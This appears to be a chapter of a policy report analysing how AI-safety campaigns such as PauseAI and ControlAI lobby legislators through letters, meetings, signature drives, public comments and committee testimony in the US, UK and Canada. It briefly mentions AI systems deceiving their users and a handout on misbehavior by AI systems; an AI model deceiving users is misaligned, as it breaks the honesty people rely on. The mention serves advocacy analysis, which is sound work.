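Language models have also made personal letters easy to produce. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, tested whether legislators' offices could tell machine-written emails from human ones. Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails on six political issues to some 7,100 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the rest. Offices answered about 17% of the human emails and 15% of the machine-written ones.

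A reply doesn't show that a legislator changed their mind, since an office can send the same stock answer to either kind of letter. The experiment does show that staff did not screen out many of the AI-written letters. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, so the small gap in reply rates has probably shrunk.

Offices have published little about how they handled mail written with chatbots in 2025 and 2026. Their oldest defense, checking addresses, can catch an invented constituent but not a real one who used a chatbot. Staff can still sort letters by topic as well as before, because they don't need to know whether a chatbot wrote a letter about AI to count it. Letters lose value at the next step, when staff decide which ones deserve a closer look. Even before chatbots were common, staff reported that automated, low-effort advocacy tools had substantially reduced the value of electronic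 messages, according to LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*. If most of the mail isn't informative, junior staff have little reason to pass it to the people who work on policy. Offices are also adopting AI. In September 2025 the House of Representatives announced that it would give staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can summarize and draft text.

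In the invented example above, 30 personal letters were strong evidence because they had only a 3% chance of arriving if few people in the district cared. Suppose a campaign can now have a chatbot write 30 different letters for 30 people who each clicked once, raising that chance to 20%. The ratio falls from 10 to 1.5, and the letters raise the legislator's estimate only from 20% to 27%, as much as the 500 form emails did. Letters that volunteers spent an evening writing are then equally weak evidence, unless they include something a staffer can check, such as a phone number to call back or an offer to come to the office.

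## Constituent meetings and lobby days

A visit is much harder to fake than a letter. Someone has to book a time, travel to the office and answer questions for half an hour, and by the end the staffer knows whether the visitor lives in the district and understands the request. Meetings are also scarce, because no office can receive a thousand visitors in a day, though a staffer can count that many emails.

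### From the request to the follow-up

Americans can request meetings with the offices of their representative and two senators. In PauseAI's US guide, Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, advises volunteers to use the request form on the legislator's website, or to email or call if there isn't one. De Simone tells them to follow up by phone if they hear nothing for two weeks, and to expect four to six weeks between the request and the meeting. A group that waits until a vote is scheduled will therefore often be too late.

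Volunteers who can't travel to Washington can ask to meet the Washington staff online, which De Simone ranks above visiting the district office in person. Democratic offices agree to this more often than Republican ones, so volunteers in rural Republican districts, whom the movement badly needs, may have to choose between a long trip to Washington and a meeting with district staff who don't work on policy.

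Volunteers will almost certainly meet a staffer instead of the legislator. De Simone's 30-minute sample agenda sets aside five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem, five for the request and ten for questions. To explain the problem, the volunteer tells a story about what has changed in AI, what could go wrong, how it affects them personally and what lawmakers can do. The personal part, such as a parent's fear for a child, is something a professional lobbyist can't supply.

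The ask should be something the legislator can do, such as cosponsoring a particular bill. García Martínez, who briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, began bringing up possible next steps earlier after a parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do. De Simone suggests that volunteers with no bill to support can ask the legislator to make AI safety a priority. That seems weak, because nobody could tell later whether the legislator had done it. Staffers usually answer that they can't speak for the member but will get back to the visitor, so most meetings end without a result to record.

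In the last ten minutes, the volunteer asks what the legislator thinks about AI and what else is happening in Congress. The answers can help a campaign even when the legislator doesn't agree to the request, if someone writes them down and shares them.

The staffer takes notes too, and these matter more than the conversation because a colleague who decides the legislator's position may see nothing else. Visitors can't control the notes, but they can make it easy to record who came, where they live and what they want. A short handout helps. De Simone recommends two pages. *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, by Alon Torres, includes a four-page handout for congressional offices on expert warnings, AI progress, misbehavior by AI systems and possible policies, along with a one-page cheat sheet for the visitor. A four-page handout can answer more questions, but a busy staffer is less likely to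 read all of it.

Volunteers then send a thank-you email that repeats the ask, write again two weeks later, and request another meeting after a month or more. Persistence sometimes works, as when one local organizer for PauseAI US followed up with his representative's office for weeks before it gave its support.

PauseAI's Australian chapter learned much about meeting legislators by trial and error. Its first meeting went badly. Later, when a Tasmanian volunteer's letter won an invitation, a more experienced member went instead. That probably improved the presentation, but the legislator didn't meet the constituent who had written. Sending both would usually be better.

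### PauseCon

PauseAI US tried to combine training with constituent meetings at PauseCon, its first national conference on grassroots lobbying, held in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. Volunteers came from New York, Texas, Idaho and Alaska, among other places. They attended a lobbying workshop, heard from local organizers, and met with congressional offices on the Monday and Tuesday. PauseAI also held a demonstration in front of the Capitol on the Monday afternoon.

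De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people. If each had visited three offices separately, they would have had 180 meetings. The real number must be lower because people from the same state share senators and often went in groups, and some offices never gave them a time. PauseAI US does not seem to have published a count of the offices visited or the commitments won.

The volunteers first asked lawmakers to support a global treaty halting the development of the most advanced AI and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in September 2025. They asked members of committees on foreign affairs or China for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for a hearing on domestic regulation.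 The organizers also wanted senators on the Commerce Committee to push for a floor vote on the Evaluation Act, which was stuck in that committee. A committee member can act on requests like these without first persuading the rest of Congress.

One participant's two days show what a volunteer could expect, though he knew far more than most visitors because he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned for many years about extinction from AI. He accompanied a constituent to the office of Representative Robert Menendez of New Jersey, then dropped in with others on Senator Cory Booker's office, where nobody was free to meet. The next day he met a staffer for Senator Andy Kim and two for Representative Donald Norcross. He then joined De Simone at the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of Texas, on behalf of a constituent who couldn't attend. Escobar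 had planned to take the meeting, but a vote delayed her and she could only say hello.

In total, there were four proper meetings and no extended conversation with a legislator. The staffers asked good questions, including how soon he expected very powerful AI and whether the group worked with AI companies. He thought the meetings had made progress but found it hard to be sure, because staffers are polite to everyone. His representatives were also all Democrats, who had little influence over Republican-controlled committees. The most concrete gain came from two other New Jersey volunteers, whose meeting gave them a lead on at least two more offices.

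Before joining PauseAI US, De Simone worked on state environmental campaigns. By his own account, he met with about 60 state legislative offices and helped persuade Massachusetts to pass a clean energy bill and California to pass one protecting pollinators, despite industry opposition. Those campaigns had bills ready to pass, and state legislators hear from far fewer people than members of Congress do. PauseCon's main requests went to members of Congress and weren't tied to bills that were ready to pass.

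### Who gets to see the legislator

Ordinary constituents have a harder time getting access to senior officials than campaign donors do. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment in which a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local members of the organization. All of these members were campaign donors, but the organization told only a randomly chosen share of the offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

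The experiment measured only who came to the meeting, so it doesn't show that donors change more votes. It does suggest that when a volunteer gets a junior staffer, the request email isn't the reason. It also means that a group can't judge its pitch by the seniority of the people who hear it.

Where a meeting takes place may matter as well as who attends. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose, Pamela Lopez, Sara Sadhwani and colleagues worked with professional lobbyists in a state legislature and found that lobbying in social settings was more effective than lobbying in offices. AI companies can afford a lot of social lobbying, which a volunteer group can't match with a 30-minute office meeting. According to Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026), a tech industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May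 2026 for three days of tours, meals and talks by executives of companies such as Google and Nvidia. Some of the aides worked for offices and committees that would shape federal AI legislation.

García Martínez describes a short meeting that was already running late when the MP offered to fetch drinks. She declined because the queue was long, but her colleague asked for a coffee. The colleague told her afterward that visitors who have time only for their talking points look like salespeople. This is only an anecdote, but the advice is easy to follow.

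In Britain, ControlAI's staff have had much better access than the volunteers in Washington. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and only 14 were with staffers alone. ControlAI also has trouble meeting legislators in the United States, so professional skill doesn't explain most of this difference. lgonza and a co-author report that in about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees there met staff at more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress. A single employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about the same time. Unlike British and Canadian legislators, members of Congress have large staffs to shield them.

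### ControlAI's 125 signatures

ControlAI's British campaign is the best-documented attempt to persuade legislators in person about AI risk. lgonza and a co-author report that the campaign gathered 125 signatures after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, almost equally divided between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds among the supporters.

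About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, a figure that leaves out anyone who signed without one. Even if that rate held for all 160 meetings, they would account for only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so must have come mostly from politicians who were already supportive or who signed without a meeting, including the 5 to 10 whose signatures the writers credit to constituents' emails. The meetings probably helped with some of these too, since early supporters introduced their colleagues.

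A rate near one in two is high for a request from strangers, but it applies only to people who agreed to meet. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, says the group began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. Most of them have still not had a briefing, and those who accepted were presumably more curious or worried than the rest. If ControlAI briefed everyone else, the rate would probably fall.

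There was also no comparison group. Hardly anyone would have signed ControlAI's statement without hearing from ControlAI, so the signatures are clearly its work, but it is harder to say how many of the same people would have signed after a good letter and a phone call. The veteran in the experiment by Camp and colleagues won no additional cosponsors by briefing legislators in person. That result may not apply to ControlAI, because a briefing can change more minds when listeners know little about the subject. The veteran was a familiar figure with a familiar cause, whereas ControlAI often told lawmakers something new. García Martínez recalls that lawmakers were very surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users.

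The statement's wording also made it easier to sign than its subject suggests. Staffers and MPs warned ControlAI early on that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 did. In the sentence with that word, signatories only report what Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have said. They then ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, which a loyal Labour MP can do without rebelling. The strongest claim they make themselves is that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.

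The cost looks low. About three people working for sixteen months is 48 staff-months, and dividing that by 125 gives roughly 0.4 staff-months, or eight working days, per signature. The choice of dates and staff changes the answer, however:

- García Martínez dates her first briefings to September 2024, three months before lgonza's starting point of December. Twenty months of work would make it about 0.5 staff-months per signature.
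- ControlAI employed 9 to 15 people in all. Counting everyone gives 1.2 to 1.9 staff-months per signature. That is too high, because some of them worked on other countries and on media, but the lower figure assumes that managers, writers and the people who built the email tool contributed nothing.
- Neither figure includes the time of the constituents who wrote in or of the MPs who recruited colleagues.

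The pace of recruitment also changed over time. García Martínez says that the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, that growth was then steady up to 40 or 50, and that it sped up after that as supporters made introductions. The published totals partly support her account. ControlAI had 31 signatories from 70 briefings around May 2025 and passed 100 by December, gaining about ten a month, up from about five. The share who signed after a briefing rose only slightly, from 44% to 48.5%, so the faster growth probably came from more meetings and from signatures without meetings, not from better persuasion. Between December and May the pace fell back to about five a month. ControlAI may have already recruited the easiest supporters, or its staff may have spent more time on debates and amendments.

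García Martínez herself names the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress as outside causes of the growing interest. A campaign with the same staff and pitch might have done much worse if it had started two years earlier.

### The comparison with older campaigns

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as fast as the best of eight other British campaigns, or faster, and with fewer resources. They disclose that some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, the group the writers come from, and much of their data came from ControlAI. They also recommend giving it more money. None of this makes the figures wrong, and they published their table so that others could check it.

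Several of the eight comparisons are poor. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and Results UK counts membership of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in two months. The reported share is 6.8% of councillors, against 8.9% of parliamentarians for ControlAI. But the 8.9% seems to come from dividing all 125 ControlAI signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Westminster houses, although 32 of them sit elsewhere. Counting only the 93 Westminster signatories gives about 6.6%.

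Three campaigns asked national politicians for a named commitment. The table uses the writers' estimates of signatures, duration and parliamentary staff, and the last two columns are ratios of those estimates.

| Campaign | Signatures | Months | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per month | Staff-months per signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | about 3 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 1–2 | 3.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
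| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 7.3 | 0.4–0.7 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 9.8 | 1.0–2.0 |

Zero Hour, which began in 2020, asks parliamentarians to support the Climate and Nature Bill. It recruited them at half ControlAI's speed but used about as much paid time per parliamentarian. It relied mainly on pressure from constituents, with more than 75,000 registered supporters and a mostly voluntary team. Its job was easier in one respect, because Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before the campaign began. Even so, its record is evidence against the idea that staff briefings are uniquely efficient.

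The Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, used more staff per signature than ControlAI but collected signatures faster. The difference in speed is larger if one counts only MPs, who have far more power over legislation than peers do. All 412 of the Big Ask's signatories were MPs, and it signed up nearly ten a month, while ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs, or about three a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up seven a month, helped by a sympathetic press and a poll showing 61% support before it launched.

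ControlAI had no such advantages. Its issue was almost unknown in Parliament, which is lgonza's main defense of its record. That is reasonable, but nobody can say how many signatures a campaign loses because its issue is unfamiliar. By this stage, the Big Ask could also point to a climate bill, which the government announced eighteen months after the campaign's launch.

### From a signature to a vote

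Signatures are supposed to lead to speeches, amendments and laws, and the first steps have happened. lgonza credits ControlAI's campaign with two debates in the House of Lords, and García Martínez says one of them was specifically about an international moratorium on superintelligence.

Another debate shows how hard it is to divide the credit. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller says that his chapter prepared a memo and draft speeches for MPs in the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025, and that this put it in a strong position to work with them on amendments to a cybersecurity bill. García Martínez cites MPs' calls for a ban on superintelligence in debates that month as a sign that ControlAI's message was spreading. Both groups could honestly count the same speech as a result of their work, and an MP who had attended one group's briefing and then read the other's memo might not know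 which had mattered.

On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled New Clause 12 (NC12) to that cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties cosponsored it. The text, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed regulations letting a government minister shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a security or operational failure and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centers would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI.

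The Commons considered it on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Sobel made the case for the clause, then said he would not push it to a vote. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, spoke for it at length, and Luke Myer backed the idea more briefly. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government direct regulated organizations when a compromised network threatened national security, and that this could include ordering one to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

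NC12 would almost certainly have been defeated if forced to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP (2026) lists three amendments that went to a vote that day, all of which lost, the closest by 162 to 246. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote and without NC12. Sobel got a meeting and a public statement of what the existing powers cover, but not the shutdown equipment, the drills or the reports on superintelligence.

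AI came up again when the bill reached the Lords. The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Opposition, complained that AI did not appear to feature in the legislation, according to Westminster Brief. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, one of ControlAI's named supporters, proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill's rules for digital services covered generative AI. The UK Parliament paper that lists the amendment describes a question about definitions, not a proposal for a kill switch.

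NC12 never went to a vote, so nobody knows how many of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement would have voted for it against their party's instructions. The number of cosponsors, 11, gives a rough idea of how many signatories will do something slightly harder than signing. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would be only about a quarter of the roughly 46 MPs who did.

A better test came in September. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government answered that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A ban goes well beyond the regulation in ControlAI's original statement. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and legislators in both countries had taken up the idea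 by September, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. If nearly all of the MPs and peers who made the request were among the 93 Westminster signatories of the original statement, roughly three-quarters of those signatories were willing to support a ban. If only half were, the share would be about 40%. Comparing the two lists of names would give the actual share, but it would only show that signing the statement predicts signing the request.

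The People's Pledge is a more hopeful precedent. In October 2011, seven months after its launch, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on Europe. But many of them had wanted one for years, so the pledge may only have recorded views they already held. Most of ControlAI's signatories first thought about superintelligence recently, and a conviction formed in one or two meetings may give way under pressure from the whips. About half of the Westminster signatories sit in the Lords, where members don't face election and party discipline is looser. Peers can speak freely and amend bills, but the Commons can overrule them.

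### Trained staff or volunteers

No study compares briefings by trained staff with visits by volunteers on the same issue. Comparing ControlAI's 48.5% with PauseCon's uncounted results wouldn't show which approach works better, because the two groups met different people in different countries and asked for different things. An MP can agree to sign a statement during the meeting, while a congressional staffer can only promise to pass on a request for a treaty.

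Staff have an advantage over volunteers because they get more practice. García Martínez says briefing, like tennis, can't be learned from books, and she has given more than 150 briefings, usually with a colleague. A lobby-day volunteer may give three in a year. Staff can also follow up for months and help draft an amendment when an MP wants one.

Volunteers have the advantage of being voters. Yan's experiment found some evidence that calls from constituents worked, but none that calls from an interest group's employee did. Zero Hour's record is consistent with this. An imprecise statement about AI also does less damage coming from a constituent than from a professional, because people don't expect constituents to be experts.

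The New Jersey participant at PauseCon found that meetings went best when one person explained the technology and another the policy. If one of them also lives in the district, the office gets both expertise and evidence about its voters in one meeting. ControlAI could test whether a constituent's presence matters with little extra effort. For the next 100 MPs who agree to a briefing, it could bring a constituent to a randomly chosen half of the meetings and compare how often each half signs. With groups of 50, only a large difference, of perhaps 25 percentage points or more, would be clearly distinguishable from chance. A difference that large would still be useful to know about, because volunteers are much easier to find than people who have given 150 briefings.

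## Public comments, written evidence and testimony

Agencies and legislatures run formal procedures for hearing from the public. They usually publish what people submit and sometimes have to answer it. After a private meeting, by contrast, outsiders can rarely check what the visitor asked for or what the office did about it.

### What officials must do with a submission

American agencies have the strongest duty to consider comments. Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which writes them as binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment in writing, and consider the comments before issuing the final version. People commonly get 30 to 60 days to comment. Agency staff, sometimes helped by contractors, sort the comments and publish answers to the significant ones. Roughly, a comment is significant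 if it raises a point that, if true, would call for a change in the rule. If the agency ignores such a point, someone harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge may send the rule back to the agency. Judges generally won't hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so a comment also preserves an argument for a later lawsuit.

British parliamentary committees invite written evidence from anyone, usually up to about 3,000 words. Clerks and specialists read it, brief the members and help draft the report. The committee doesn't have to answer any particular submission. Select committees investigate a subject and can make recommendations, which the government has two months to answer. A committee examining a bill makes no such recommendations, so evidence sent to it helps only if a member uses it in a speech or an amendment.

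Committee members have almost no duty to act on spoken testimony and can ignore all of it, but reporters transcribe the session, and staff go back to the transcript when they draft a report. Committees in Congress and in the British and Canadian parliaments choose their own witnesses. In Congress and in Canada, each witness usually gets about five minutes to speak before members ask questions, while British committees normally go straight to the questions.

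### Technical comments and mass campaigns

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report to it when they train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose 10,000 people had sent the same message asking for a halt to AI development instead. The department could have answered all of them in a sentence, by saying that it had no power to order one. Now suppose a single engineer had shown, with figures, that companies could train equally dangerous models below the threshold. The department would have had to lower the threshold or explain why not. (The proposal stalled after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.)

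The political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues have studied more than a thousand mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016. *Lost in the Flood?* (2020) found that the agency engaged less with these campaigns than with other comments, and was less likely to make the changes that campaigns requested. Part of the gap may arise because campaigns tend to form around the most contested rules and to make bigger demands.

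Devin Judge-Lord analyzed tens of millions of comments to federal agencies and found that organized campaigns produced the great majority of them, and that a fairly small number of advocacy groups ran most of those campaigns. He argues that politicians can learn from a campaign how many people care about an issue. A campaign may therefore get members of Congress to press the agency, even if the comments contain nothing the agency has to answer.

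AI safety groups would struggle to match the number of comments from environmental organizations that can generate hundreds of thousands. They are much better placed to write technical comments, because unusually many of their supporters work on AI.

### The AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. Because this was a request for information and not a proposed rule, officials had no legal duty to respond to the comments. They had also already chosen a goal that left little room for a pause in AI development. According to NITRD, the federal computing research program that helped run the request, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance".

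In *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to analyze the 10,068 responses the government published. Individuals sent 9,313 of them, or about 93%, and over 90% of these individual comments were very short, negative and without substantive proposals. Around 95% of the individual comments were about copyright, many of them focusing on artists. That leaves about 470 comments from individuals on all other subjects, including any about extinction.

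Copyright campaigners submitted by far the most comments, but the AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, did not address copyright. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) even presented the volume of comments as a sign of Americans' "deep interest" in the future of AI, alongside a statement that the country must remain the global leader in it.

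Organizations did somewhat better, or at least the plan included some of what they wanted. IFP picked out the 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 605 concerned evidence of AI's risks, such as standard tests for dangerous capabilities and funding for research into how models work. The plan called for both. But many organizations had asked for them, and officials may have wanted them anyway, so neither can be credited to a single submission. The plan also wasn't binding. IAPP's *AI in every home* contrasts it with three executive orders, on "woke AI", permits for data centers, and exports, that did bind federal agencies.

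An analyst facing 10,000 submissions starts by filtering them, and IFP filtered by whether an organization had signed. A volunteer with a detailed proposal is therefore probably better off submitting it under a group's name.

### Fake and machine-written comments

The worst known case of fake comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A college student had generated another 7.7 million opposing repeal, under invented names. The commission repealed the rules and said it had not relied on comments without substance.

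In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the government received on the proposal. People Weiss asked to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance. He then told the government what he had done.

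Agencies have mostly responded by managing the volume of comments, without trying to verify every author. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider publishing one copy of identical comments with the number received, labeling computer-generated comments, and letting people ask agencies to remove comments falsely filed in their names.

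Agencies can be more relaxed about AI-written comments than congressional offices can be about AI-written letters. Legislators read letters to learn what voters think, so a letter with no real voter behind it is useless to them. Agencies are looking for arguments, and a good argument about a threshold is equally good whoever or whatever drafted it. A chatbot can therefore help a volunteer write a useful technical comment. But ten thousand rewordings of that comment are about as useful as the original alone, and they take staff time away from other people's arguments.

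### Written evidence in Britain and Australia

PauseAI UK sent written evidence to the Commons committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. By its own account, it wanted the government's AI Security Institute to have a way to hear about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, and it was also contacting MPs and peers about amendments. Iqbal Mohamed later put forward an amendment that the chapter had proposed. However, he already knew the chapter from the Westminster Hall debate, so he may have got the idea from a conversation or an email rather than from the written evidence.

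A written submission is more likely to be read carefully if it goes to a select committee inquiry. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) drew on just over 70 written submissions and ten sessions with witnesses. The committee called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. PauseAI UK also wants legislation, but so do many other organizations, and the committee's main reasons were discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. Prime Minister Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

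Small groups are also easier to notice in Australia than in the United States. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of government consultations on AI in three countries, counts 161 individuals, 106 firms and 65 nonprofits among the Australian respondents. A volunteer chapter like PauseAI's would be one of a few hundred respondents there. But the study also argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI, so being easy to notice may not be enough.

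### State hearings

California lets the public speak on bills at committee hearings, but only briefly. Typically, each side has two main witnesses, who get about two minutes each. Everyone else lines up at the microphone to give a name, an organization and a position. A volunteer who travels to Sacramento may get ten seconds, which shows that someone made the trip but leaves no time for an argument. Letters leave a more lasting record, because committee staff list the organizations that support and oppose a bill in the written analysis that members receive before they vote.

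The effect of testimony is even harder to separate from other influences than the effect of phone calls. Famous scientists took opposing sides on SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the largest AI models. The legislature passed it, but the governor, who is not part of the committee process, vetoed it. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. In New York, standing committees usually vote on bills without taking public testimony, so supporters of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, had to rely mainly on letters, meetings and the press.

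### The Canadian hearings

Canada has given AI safety campaigners their best access to parliamentary committees. ControlAI says it has testified to four: the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications, and the House committees on ethics and on industry. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the group's work, including many private briefings, led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence.

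That is probably more accurate about the choice of witnesses than about the studies themselves. On 17 September 2025, the ethics committee adopted a motion to study AI, its challenges and how to regulate it, a subject many MPs would have wanted to study anyway. The witnesses who warned of extinction did come from a small circle. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute testified on 26 November 2025, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada on 26 January 2026, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute on 2 February 2026. The committee's *Evidence, Number 019* (2025), *Evidence, Number 024* (2026) and *Evidence, Number 025* (2026) record their testimony.

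The session of 1 December 2025 shows how little time a witness gets. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour appeared for Conjecture, an AI safety company. They also told the committee that Leahy advised ControlAI and that Alfour had helped found it. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence, Number 020* (2025), Leahy made three recommendations:

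- Canada should publicly recognize superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction.
- It should begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit its development.
- It should prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

Alfour spent most of his five minutes explaining the danger, and the chair stopped him just as he began an example of what Canada could do at home. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative MP, then raised the concern that other countries might pull ahead if Canada slowed down, which any such campaign has to answer. Hardy had used most of his six minutes, so Alfour had 20 seconds to reply and again did not finish. Witnesses with five minutes should probably make their request before explaining the danger.

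The hearing had some effect on Linda Lapointe, a Liberal MP, who said that the committee usually heard about AI's positive aspects and that she found the testimony "very disturbing". But the committee was gathering evidence for a study and had no bill before it, so there was no vote for the witnesses to influence.

The study then slowed down. By late April 2026 the chair was complaining that other priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were keeping the committee from its work on AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The committee doesn't seem to have published a final report on AI since. The industry committee held its last meeting on AI on 16 June, and Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, wrote that its report was due once the House returned in the fall.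 Legree (2026) reports in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that Parliament now has so many AI studies under way that MPs from several parties are interested in a standing committee on AI.

Earlier Canadian testimony achieved little for campaigners. During the previous Parliament, Jérémie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI urged MPs to use a pending AI bill to ban systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to IT Business' *AI systems with WMD power will be here soon*. The bill died when Prime Minister Trudeau resigned and suspended Parliament, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*.

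### One warning traced from a hearing to a report

People who defend testimony often say that it rarely changes votes but matters because it enters the record, where others can cite it later. The best Canadian example partly supports this view. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, testified to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology on 26 February 2026. Tessari L'Allié spoke at the same meeting, and Yoshua Bengio spoke two weeks later. In its interim report in June, the committee quoted Hinton's warning that people may not be able to control digital beings more intelligent than themselves. Its list of AI's risks included a warning by many experts, including inventors of critical AI technologies, of an existential threat to humanity. The committee also named emergency preparedness for superintelligence as a priority for future study.

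The warning therefore reached an official list of priorities about four months after a witness gave it, but without the remedy. None of the committee's seven recommendations calls for a ban on superintelligence or a treaty. The closest one calls for a legal framework with an independent regulator and rigorous testing before companies release AI systems. This matches testimony about such testing, but the committee linked the idea particularly to chatbots. A recent tragedy in the small community of Tumbler Ridge had also renewed interest in regulating AI.

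ControlAI can't claim this report as a result of its own testimony. The social affairs committee is not among the four that ControlAI lists, and ControlAI does not appear in the committee's lists of witnesses and written submissions up to 8 May. ControlAI may have briefed some senators, but Hinton and Bengio didn't need a campaign to be invited. The Senate human rights committee, which did hear from ControlAI, studied AI's effects on human rights and economic security. That committee's summary in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* opens with jobs, inequality and workplace surveillance.

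A report can closely match government policy without having influenced it. The social affairs committee was pleased that Canada's new national AI strategy matched many of the committee's observations, but it noted that the government had developed the strategy separately. The strategy also came out before the report.

However, the record can keep a defeated idea under discussion. Nearly two years after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the committee listed it among the foreign laws that Canada might look to for inspiration.

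Ordinary people can get into this record alongside the famous witnesses. The committee had received only 28 written submissions by 8 May, and seven came from private individuals who never appeared as witnesses. It published them all. The endnotes to its report also quote testimony and submissions relevant to particular findings, so a group can check whether the committee quoted it. The committee was still accepting submissions in June, and its final report is due by 31 December 2026. If that report recommends emergency planning for superintelligence, the warning will be closer to becoming policy.

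## Legal complaints, court briefs and appeals to attorneys general

People who file a legal complaint want an existing law enforced, while those who testify to a committee usually want a new one. A complaint can therefore succeed even if most legislators have no interest in AI. But few people have the legal right to bring a case against an AI company, and volunteers are rarely among them.

### Who may use which instrument

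Anyone can complain to a regulator. The regulator chooses which complaints to pursue and may investigate for months without telling the person who complained.

An amicus brief is advice to a court from someone who isn't a party to the case. Trial judges can decline to accept one. The brief's writer can't call witnesses, settle or appeal, so the brief helps only if it bears on a question the parties are already disputing.

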